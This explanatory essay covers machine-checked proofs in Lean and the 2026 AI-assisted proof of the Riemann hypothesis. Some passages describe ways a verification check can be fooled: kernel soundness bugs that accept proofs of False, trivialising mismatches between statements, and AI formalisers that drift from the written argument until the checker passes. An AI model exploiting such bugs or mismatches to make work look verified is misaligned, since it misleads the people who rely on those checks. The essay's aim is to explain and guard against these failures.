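Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of 3 is `Nat`, the natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions that have that type, so the kernel checks a proof by working out its type and comparing it with the statement. The kernel replaces "7 is odd" with its definition, which requires a number *k* and a proof that 7 = 2*k* + 1. The proof uses 3 for *k*, which leaves 7 = 2 × 3 + 1 to prove. Since `rfl` only proves that a thing equals itself, the kernel computes the right-hand side, gets 7, and accepts the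 theorem. If the proof had used 4, the kernel would have got 9 and rejected it.

De Moura, who created Lean, uses a slightly harder example, the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. Its proof is a function. Given a *k* for which *n* = 2*k* + 1, the function returns 2*k*² + 2*k* and a proof that doubling this number and adding 1 gives *n*². The kernel checks the function once, which establishes the theorem for every odd number.

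The kernel checks the proof term, which is a fully written-out expression. People seldom write long proof terms by hand. They write short commands, and the rest of Lean turns these into a proof term. The kernel does the same few things whether the term came from a mathematician, a search program or a language model making guesses. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, lists these as simplifying expressions, deciding whether two of them are equal by definition, and working out types.

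Checking a proof establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions the proof starts from (Lee 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and the third, the axiom of choice, lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. A user can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and keep working, but `sorry` then appears in the list as an extra axiom.

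The list of axioms behind a proof can change even when the proof file doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem about even numbers whose proof used two axioms in one release of Lean and three in the next. The theorem's meaning stayed the same, but the new release used a different proof of a background fact.

### What if the kernel is wrong?

Anyone who relies on Lean's kernel is trusting a program, and programs have bugs. Lean can therefore export a proof term as plain data for other programs to check. One of these is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language from the official kernel. When both check a proof, a mistake in it goes undetected only if both miss it.

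In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you will always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains why the disproof was invalid. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, had failed to check part of a certain kind of nested definition, so it could accept a proof of `False`, a statement from which every other statement follows. A week-old copy of nanoda, a separate proof checker, did inspect that part but had an unrelated bug, and the proof relied on both bugs. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the problem.

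Lawrence Paulson, who formalised the domino problem in Isabelle, took this as a reason to doubt the value of a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. He compared storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too. Two days later de Moura reported that a search with an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. Those mistakes don't quite contradict Paulson, because they came from a deliberate search and not from a published theorem, but they are good evidence that a second checker is worth having as long as people keep it up to date.

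A stronger remedy is a checker that has itself been proved correct. De Moura announced two of these in October, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Anthropic's AI system Claude wrote the first, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Claude also proved that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False` if set theory is consistent. The second, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into another programming language, made to guard against faults in the software that runs con-leche. Con-leche is fast enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library, in about 100 seconds. Hales puts the library at nearly 300,000 theorems.

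Checking a result by machine still requires some trust. The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and that proof assumes set theory is consistent. Even someone who runs several checkers relies on that assumption and on their hardware.

### Buzzard's four questions

A valid proof is useful only if it proves the intended statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 45 per cent came with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has spent years promoting Lean, responded with a guide to such releases, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog, Xena. He advised readers of any Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it, to ask four questions. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the one in ordinary language? Will the code compile? Does it really prove the statement in Lean? And does the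 proof depend on a kernel bug?

His example of a bad match is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile. This mistake would do little damage, since nobody could prove the result. A mistake that makes a hard theorem easy is more dangerous, because someone can then prove the wrong statement and every checker will accept the proof.

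An expert can spot the missing condition in Buzzard's example at a glance, but some statements are much longer. The formal classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the exceptional groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks that by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom proved it. This is partly convincing, because if the definition of the Monster were wrong, the real Monster would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The argument is weaker for mistakes that make the list too long, because a proof that every simple group is on the list would still hold if the list had an extra entry.

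Code and paper may also differ because somebody stopped before formalizing the whole paper. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved more. Artificial Wasteland used Buzzard's questions to check 26 Lean files behind its own web pages. It found that six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

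A machine compiles the code, though it may have to be a large one. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer where hostile code could do no harm, but soon ran out of memory. He refused to comment on the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

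Even with the earlier answers, the code may not prove the intended statement, because a large library can contain its own definitions. A theorem with the right name and wording might use a word in a sense that makes it trivial. Lean's *Comparator* program checks for this. A person writes the statement in a separate file that uses only trusted definitions, and the program compares it with the theorem in the untrusted library. It can also run nanoda as a second check on the proof.

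Kernel bugs need separate attention, because they can let a checker accept a false proof of exactly the right statement. The developers warn in the Lean (2026) release notes that the July bug works even against comparator. The remedy is to run several current checkers. Breitner says he has yet to see an AI agent exploit a Lean bug unprompted, so for now running several checkers is mainly a precaution.

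Machines can therefore do nearly all the work on three of Buzzard's questions, but someone has to understand the statement. Even Comparator needs a trusted version of it to compare with. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this was easier than usual for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib.

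AI systems have a mixed record at checking whether a formal translation means the same as the original. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that translates theorems into Lean and then reviews the translations. On 143 problems in theoretical computer science, nearly all its statements compiled, but only 57 to 62 per cent meant the same as the originals. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, mostly using AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked at one of the books and concluded that its success rate was zero, not the 56 per cent Meta had reported.

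People thus have to understand the claim even when nobody understands the proof, but this is usually a much smaller task. A few pages of background can explain what Fermat's Last Theorem claims, while no reader will get through 13 million lines. A statement that is faithful to the official problem may still disappoint. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, seems eligible for a million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole". A machine can compare a proof with the official wording of a problem, but people have to judge whether that wording captures what they wanted to know.

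### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

The Navier–Stokes result came with both a paper and a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof does not confirm the paper.

They begin with a school-level example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof of the claim, but based it on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who took the Lean check as an endorsement of the written proof would have been misled.

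They found subtler differences between OpenAI's paper and the Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of the function it comes from. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, because it adds up a different series along the way. This doesn't affect the final theorem, since the functions involved have derivatives of every order, but Lean has not confirmed the lemma as printed. An estimate involving pressure differs more, in both the bound and the argument for it, because the paper relies on a published theorem about certain operations on functions while the Lean proof uses an easier case.

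Such departures from the written proof are to be expected. The AI drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, submits it, and revises it until Lean's kernel accepts it. Nothing in this process checks whether the Lean proof keeps the original reasoning. If the written proof contains a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they make no claim about whether the paper's argument is correct. They argue that the paper needs refereeing like any other. This is right, and it matters most to people who want to understand the result. They will study the paper because it is the readable version, but no machine has checked it.

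They also offer a general argument that faithful translation is harder than any problem a computer can solve. A textbook might define *n* as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers, set *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and remark that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The remark is trivial if *n* exists but meaningless otherwise. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether *n* exists, even with a device that could tell whether any given program will ever stop. Lean gives no warning of this difficulty, because its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 by convention when the set is empty, so *r* becomes 1 and the proof goes through.

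This example illustrates hidden conventions, but the theorem behind it is weaker support for worries about real papers, because it only rules out a translator that succeeds on every conceivable text. Human translators and referees can't do that either, and they still read most textbooks correctly. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code are better evidence because they occurred in a real paper.

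One possible reply is that a formal proof need not follow the written one. Chen and colleagues noticed that their system sometimes replaced a construction with one that made the rest of the proof easier. In an illustrative case, a proof needs a number at least as large as both of the non-negative numbers *A* and *B*. A mathematician would take the larger, while the system took *A* + *B* + 1. They recommend letting AI agents adapt proofs like this because it can simplify the arguments. That is surely right for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but such changes become a problem when people present the Lean code as a check of the paper.

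Formalisation can follow a written proof closely, especially when people do it. In December 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his theorems because he had "some small lingering doubts" about it. A team under Johan Commelin finished the check in July 2022 and found that the proof needed only minor corrections. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using the Lean proof assistant as a guide. They learned enough from following the argument this way to improve it.

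Filippo Nuccio, one of the contributors, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that people who formalise mathematics understand it better, and that what they produce is a record of this understanding. This is plausible when someone has spent months deciding how to state each lemma, but much less so when AI agents write the code in eleven days, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to formalise the same theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

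### Checking by asking questions

A formal proof is a text that a checker can go through alone. In the 1980s computer scientists found that a checker can confirm some claims without such a text by asking a prover questions and tossing coins to choose them. They named this method an interactive proof. The prover may have unlimited computing power, while the checker has very little.

A graph here is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Showing someone the relabelling is enough to convince them that two graphs are isomorphic. It is harder to convince them that no relabelling works. Trying every possibility is impractical even for small graphs, because 20 points can be relabelled in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

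Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way round this. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels, shows the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, but shuffling the labels can't turn one into the other. A prover who can tell the graphs apart will therefore answer correctly every time.

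Suppose the prover is lying and both graphs are really hexagons with different labels. A shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover cannot tell how the coin landed and has to guess. Even with a very powerful computer, the prover has only a one-in-two chance of being right each time. The chance of passing 20 rounds is one in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million, and the checker can ask for more rounds to reduce it further.

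A colour-blind person could use the same method to find out whether two balls differ in colour. They show a friend one ball in each hand, choose whether to swap the balls behind their back, then show them again and ask whether they swapped. If the friend is right 20 times running, the balls almost certainly look different to the friend. The colour-blind person then has excellent grounds for believing in a difference they cannot see.

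This method works for far more than graphs. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with modest resources can, by questioning a prover, verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an enormous amount of time. One such problem is deciding who wins from a given position in the game Hex, on a board of any size. The prover could convince the checker that White wins even though the checker cannot analyse the game.

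Unlike a formal proof, this kind of check always leaves some chance of error, although more rounds can make that chance as small as anyone likes. It is also hard for the checker to convince anyone else. Someone who reads a record of the 20 rounds can't tell whether the coin tosses were secret, because the prover and the checker could have agreed on them beforehand.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

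In the graph test, an honest checker already knows the answer to every question and learns only that the prover knows it too. A dishonest checker could learn more by sending in a third graph and finding out which of the two it matches. To prevent this, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson added a step in which the checker first shows that they made the shuffled graph according to the rules. This makes the test a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

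Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985 as a way to convince a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. By their definition, a proof reveals nothing else if the checker could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole conversation without the prover's help. The checker then learns nothing they could not have worked out alone, except that the claim is true.

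For example, suppose the prover has found a way to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, and wants to keep it secret. Four colours are enough for every map, but only some can be coloured with three, and finding such a colouring for a large map can be very hard. In each round, the prover swaps the three colours at random, perhaps turning every red country blue and every blue one green, and puts each country's colour in a locked box. The checker picks any two countries that share a border. The prover opens those two boxes, and the checker confirms that the colours differ. They then repeat the process with a new random swap.

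If the map has no three-colouring, at least one border will have the same colour on both sides, however the prover fills the boxes. On a map with 100 borders, the checker has at least a 1 per cent chance of finding such a border in each round, so a bluffing prover has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 1,375 rounds. An honest prover always passes, and in every round the checker sees only two different colours chosen at random, which anyone could have made up. The random swaps stop the checker from piecing together the colouring from different rounds. In practice, encryption replaces the boxes, so the guarantee also depends on nobody being able to break it.

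Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that this works for far more than maps, because one can translate any claim with a reasonably short, checkable proof into a claim about colouring with three colours. This includes the claim that a given theorem has a formal proof of at most a certain length. In principle, someone with a Lean proof could convince other mathematicians that it exists without showing them any of it.

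Those mathematicians would have very strong grounds for believing the theorem without having to trust the prover, since a liar would almost certainly have failed the test. But they couldn't explain the theorem or adapt its proof to a related problem. The checker of the coloured map is in the same position. If two more countries came to share a border, the prover could see at once from the colouring whether it still worked, but the checker would have to ask the prover.

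## How well is the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis understood?

Number theorists have been in a similar position to that checker since 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that computers accepted within hours but nobody could fully explain. Unlike the checker, they have the whole proof and can study it. By early December they could explain how the hypothesis follows from one hard estimate about prime numbers, but the readable accounts still left out the proof of that estimate.

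### What the hypothesis says

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and near a large number *n* about one number in ln *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Summing these proportions up to a million (strictly, integrating 1/ln *t*) gives an estimate of 78,628 primes, which is 130 too many.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how large such gaps can grow. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the gap at any *x* from 2,657 upwards is less than √*x* · ln *x* / (8π). This allows a gap of about 550 at a million and about 1.1 million at a trillion. The actual gap at a trillion is 38,263, out of about 37.6 billion primes. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that essentially no tighter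 general limit is possible.

Riemann's own statement concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ⋯, which Leonhard Euler had shown equals a product with one factor for each prime. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that every other zero has real part ½. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the gap between the prime count and the estimate. If the zero has real part σ, the wave's height grows like *x* to the power σ. These zeros come in pairs, with real parts σ and 1 − σ. If one had a real part other than ½, then one of its pair would have a real part above ½, and that zero's wave would eventually outgrow √*x*.

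Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Yates (2026) recalls in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Those results are now theorems, and would be even if nobody ever understood the proof.

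### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. He published a four-page announcement and 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines, but no paper. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the files had any comments. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that one short file states the whole claim and another proves it by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files.

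The statement of the Riemann hypothesis comes from Mathlib and takes two lines. It requires every *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0 to have real part ½, unless *s* is 1 or one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on. The exception for 1 is harmless, because the zeta function has no value there and Lean has to assign it one by convention.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the proof on the day of its release. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all the files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three usual axioms. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. The independent checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, and the verified kernel con-leche accepted it in just over three. An older copy of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it did not support one kind of definition used there. Another checker,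 lean4lean, rejected no files, though it hit its default step limit on five and accepted them only after Sutherland raised the limit.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after going through Buzzard's four questions. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same exported file, so the result did not depend on one person's computer.

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a different proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that readers using AI models soon reported problems in the draft. Mathematicians were still working through it on 24 November, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Masullo had written for human readers,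 who could follow his reasoning but could not yet say whether it was right. They could tell that Alpöge's proof was right but had trouble following its reasoning.

### How much Alpöge followed

Alpöge worked with Claude for months, guiding it repeatedly, whereas OpenAI obtained most of the results it released in October from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. By his own account, Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas that he had seen at work in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

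The last part of the proof relies on automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions, and Alpöge said he had "little mastery" of the more complicated kinds it needs. Claude compiled the timeline of the discovery in his announcement. Alpöge warned that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a machine's summary, which might make no sense. His account is therefore good evidence of where the main idea came from, but much weaker evidence of how the final steps work.

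Claude also produced a written version of the proof, which Alpöge withheld because he thought it unreadable. Its length has been reported as 60,000 pages and as 250,000. Alpöge, who had the unpublished text, said it had passed 250,000 pages, so that is the figure to use. Some of that length was padding. He recalled that the proof of the first theorem began by observing that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½.

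### Stepanov's argument and repeated zeros

Alpöge says his proof descends from an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. In 1969, Stepanov found a simpler way to prove some cases of a related hypothesis about equations in modular arithmetic, where only remainders matter.

Suppose we keep only remainders after division by 13 in the equation *y*² = *x*³ − *x*. There are 13 possible values of *x*, and each gives two values of *y*, one or none, depending on whether *x*³ − *x* is a square. We would expect about 13 solutions, but there are 7. The counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis says that for any prime *p* the number of solutions to this equation differs from *p* by at most 2√*p*. For 13 that allows a difference of up to about 7.2, and the actual difference is 6.

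Stepanov's method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, even when repeated zeros are counted repeatedly. The polynomial (*x* − 5)³, for example, has degree 3, and its only zero, at 5, has multiplicity three, meaning that it counts three times. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero of multiplicity *m* at every point he wanted to count. If there are *N* such points, then *N* × *m* is at most *d*, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*.

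The multiplicity matters because the polynomial's degree is roughly *m* times the expected number of points, plus an overhead proportional to *p*. Dividing by *m* bounds the number of points by the expected number plus a term proportional to *p*/*m*. With *m* = 1, that term is as large as the whole range of *x*, so the bound is useless. The construction still works when *m* is about √*p*, and the term then shrinks to a multiple of √*p*, which is the size of error the theorem allows.

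This gives only an upper limit, but a second equation provides a lower one. The number 2 is not a square in arithmetic modulo 13, so any *x* that gives no solutions to *y*² = *x*³ − *x* gives two solutions to 2*y*² = *x*³ − *x*, and vice versa. The two counts, 7 and 19, therefore add up to 26. The upper limit of 20 applies to both counts, so each must be at least 6.

This argument is difficult to move to ordinary primes because it uses multiplicity. To show that a polynomial has a repeated zero, one differentiates it and checks that the derivative is zero at the same point, but whole numbers have no derivative. Alpöge wrote that finding multiplicity among the integers would be something like differentiating whole numbers.

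An entry for 9 October in his timeline describes a possible substitute. It involves theta functions, which are sums such as 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + ⋯, with the square numbers as exponents. On certain curves with extra symmetry, differentiating a theta function *a* times and rescaling gives a number divisible by certain primes *p* about *a*/*p* times. This repeated divisibility is the closest equivalent, for whole numbers, of a repeated zero. One such curve is *y*² = *x*³ − *x*, for which the primes are those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Differentiating 700 times should therefore yield roughly a hundred factors of 7.

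The full proof gets its multiplicity from theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form into another by multiplying it by a theta function in two sets of variables and then integrating over the first set, which leaves a form in the second. Alpöge and Claude considered joining many lifts into a chain, with each lift simulating one more unit of multiplicity. Claude proposed using about √*X* lifts to handle a sum over the primes up to *X*, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million.

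Alpöge expected this proposal to shock other mathematicians, since a chain that grows with the size of the problem is a very strange object. He added, "And yet, what else could it be?" Stepanov's argument suggests what he meant. It needs a multiplicity of about √*p* to reduce the error to about √*p*. If each lift counts as one unit of multiplicity, about √*X* lifts are needed.

### From an estimate to the hypothesis

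Readers of the Lean code have pieced together how the argument fits into a proof of the hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into an estimate about primes, a deduction from that estimate, and a final use of symmetry. The estimate concerns sums of this kind:

*G*(*y*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*y*/*n* − 1) − *y* ln *y* + (1 + γ)*y*

The sum runs over the whole numbers *n* up to *y*. The weight Λ(*n*) is ln *p* if *n* is a power of the prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. For *y* = 10, only 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute, and their terms add up to 9.11. Subtracting 23.03 and adding 15.77 leaves about 1.86.

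If the Riemann hypothesis is true, *G*(*y*) must stay within about 0.046√*y* of ln 2π (about 1.84). At *y* = 10 the difference is 0.02 and the limit is 0.15. The main terms cancel almost completely, leaving a mixture of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave whose height grows like *y*⁰·⁶, which would eventually exceed the limit.

The hard part of the proof is showing that certain combinations of such sums never rise much above √*y* for any *y* in a long range. Each range runs from some number *Y* to *Y*³ᐟ², for example from 10,000 to a million, and the proof finds suitable ranges with *Y* as large as needed. Like Stepanov's polynomial, the estimate gives an upper bound but no lower bound.

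A ceiling is enough because waves go up as well as down. Each wave repeats at regular intervals of ln *y*, and the range is long enough for it to reach a peak. If some zero had a real part above ½, its wave would rise through the ceiling somewhere in a late enough range. The proof keeps the relevant weights positive so that combining the sums cannot cancel this wave. No zero therefore has a real part above ½. A zero below ½ would have a partner above ½, so every zero in question lies on the line.

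A machine has checked these last two parts separately, with the estimate as an explicit assumption, and a number theorist can follow them with fairly standard tools. The estimate uses the theta lifts. It also uses Galois representations, which describe symmetries among the solutions of polynomial equations, and bounds on related objects called Galois cohomology.

### Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses

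Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has gone furthest in writing the argument out for human readers. He used three AI systems, Claude, Codex and Gemini, to produce a guide, posting a 164-page version the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the next day. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide covers only the zeta function and aims for the style of classical number theory.

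Rubinstein deduces the Riemann hypothesis from what he calls the main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and from two estimates that he proves using published theorems. He leaves the main inequality unproved but reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms. He proves none of these outright, and he says which ingredients he takes from the Lean code. He also works through the simplest case in full, which involves the lemniscate, a figure-of-eight curve closely tied to the equation *y*² = *x*³ − *x*.

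Lean has checked a complete proof, so the thirteen hypotheses do not put the theorem in doubt. Rubinstein also ran four checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. Someone who has studied his guide can say why the zeros must lie on the line if the main inequality holds, and which thirteen hypotheses the inequality depends on. The human explanation stops there, and a reader who wants to know why those hypotheses are true has to turn to the code.

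### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers had meanwhile started a project to delete all the code that the final theorems did not use. Jay reports that this would have removed only about 8 per cent of the 17 million lines, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a much shorter proof he had written with colleagues and Claude. It comes in a readable edition, with explanatory notes and a guide to the files, and a compact edition that keeps the code as short as possible. Rubinstein and Sutherland both put the number of files in the original at 175,187, and Jay gives the other sizes.

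| Version | Lines of code | All lines | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | about 15 million | about 17 million | 175,187 |
| Readable edition, 25 November | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

Reports of the original's length differ, probably because some people count blank lines and others don't. The original has about 200 times as many lines of code as the compact edition, or about 150 times as many lines in total. Reading the original at one line of code a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 125 years of working days, and reading the compact edition would take about 160 days. Jay adds that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary 12-core computer can compile the compact edition in an hour or two.

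The new, compact edition proves the same five theorems, stated in the same words. Rubinstein confirmed that the statements matched by running it through Lean's *Comparator* program, which took five hours. Six kernels accepted the proof, including con-leche and con-ron.

The first proof was therefore long mostly because of how Claude wrote it, and the theorem needs far fewer than 17 million lines. The volunteers found that the concluding argument took up 6.6 per cent of the original, or more than a million lines. The rest built tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Sernau's team fitted the conclusion and all its tools into 76,000 lines, so they must have found shorter ways to prove both the conclusion and the background theory. Alpöge had predicted this, writing that he might have built "lots of strange suboptimal choices" into the proof and that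 he expected short arguments to follow quickly.

Jay estimates that the compact edition would come to fewer than 1,300 pages as ordinary mathematics. This assumes that a line of the new code corresponds to as much text as a line of the old, which seems unlikely because the new code was packed as tightly as possible. The estimate also starts from the padded text of 250,000 pages. Still, a proof of one or two thousand pages is long but not unheard of, and a group of specialists could divide it between them.

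The shortening did not by itself explain why the estimate holds, but it gave people something they could study, and they began almost at once. On 2 December the mathematician Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a derivation based on Alpöge's proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. She shows that it is enough to control an average of a weighted sum over primes at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, because sampling at those points misses none of the zeros that matter. She also restates the remaining estimate in a form that does not depend on a choice of coordinates, but she does not derive its central bound.

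### Who can explain which parts

Terence Tao uses the word "digestion" for the work by which mathematicians absorb a correct proof and make it usable. On the day of the announcement, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranked three new results by Alpöge and various colleagues by how far they had been digested. A proof that the equations for a fluid without friction can break down in a finite time came first, because it came with a paper people could read. A similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, came second. Its paper was technically readable but still needed to be written up properly. The strategy was broadly clear, which was to compute an approximate solution and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

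Tao's order probably still holds, but the Riemann proof is now closer to the other two. Its strategy is now broadly clear as well, at least to someone willing to accept the thirteen hypotheses. Tao also saw one advantage in its having a human author whom other mathematicians could question. This helps with the main idea, but less with the parts that Alpöge says he has not yet mastered. He has promised to do his best to understand the whole argument and write it up.

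Understanding the arithmetic half of the proof takes different expertise. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and few mathematicians know all of that well. Jack Thorne of Cambridge, who works on Galois representations and automorphic forms, is better placed than most to explain it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians came to his talk on the proof on 1 December. The turnout suggests that mathematicians want an explanation, but it doesn't show that they understand the proof yet. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

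Kevin Buzzard has remarked that nobody yet knows why the theorem is true. That is fair if "why" includes the estimate, which is an upper bound on certain sums. Rubinstein and Holtz can explain why such a bound forces the zeros onto a line, and how a higher bound would affect the conclusion. In Stepanov's argument, a mathematician can also explain where the bound comes from by pointing to the polynomial and counting its zeros. Nobody has published an equally plain account of how a chain of theta lifts produces the bound for the primes.

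It is also unclear whether the proof contains a new kind of mathematics. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians valued problems like this one because a solution would surely need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks that, as far as anyone can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching deeper than any human could. But he warns that he is not a mathematician, and he based his maps on an automatic sorting of the proof's steps into fields, which can show how widely the proof ranges but not whether it joins those fields in a new way. Williams judged on 24 November that the code was too long and too rough for anyone to say whether the mathematics was new. Alpöge,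 who is not a neutral judge, calls one of his two starting ideas "new and shocking". If theta lifts do supply the multiplicity that Stepanov got from derivatives, that would seem to be a new connection of the sort Tao had in mind.

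## Do some true results have no short explanation?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank from about 17 million lines to 113,000 in five days, but that doesn't guarantee that other long proofs can be shortened. When the only known proof of a theorem is too long to read, there may be no short proof, or there may be one that nobody has found or that depends on concepts nobody knows yet.

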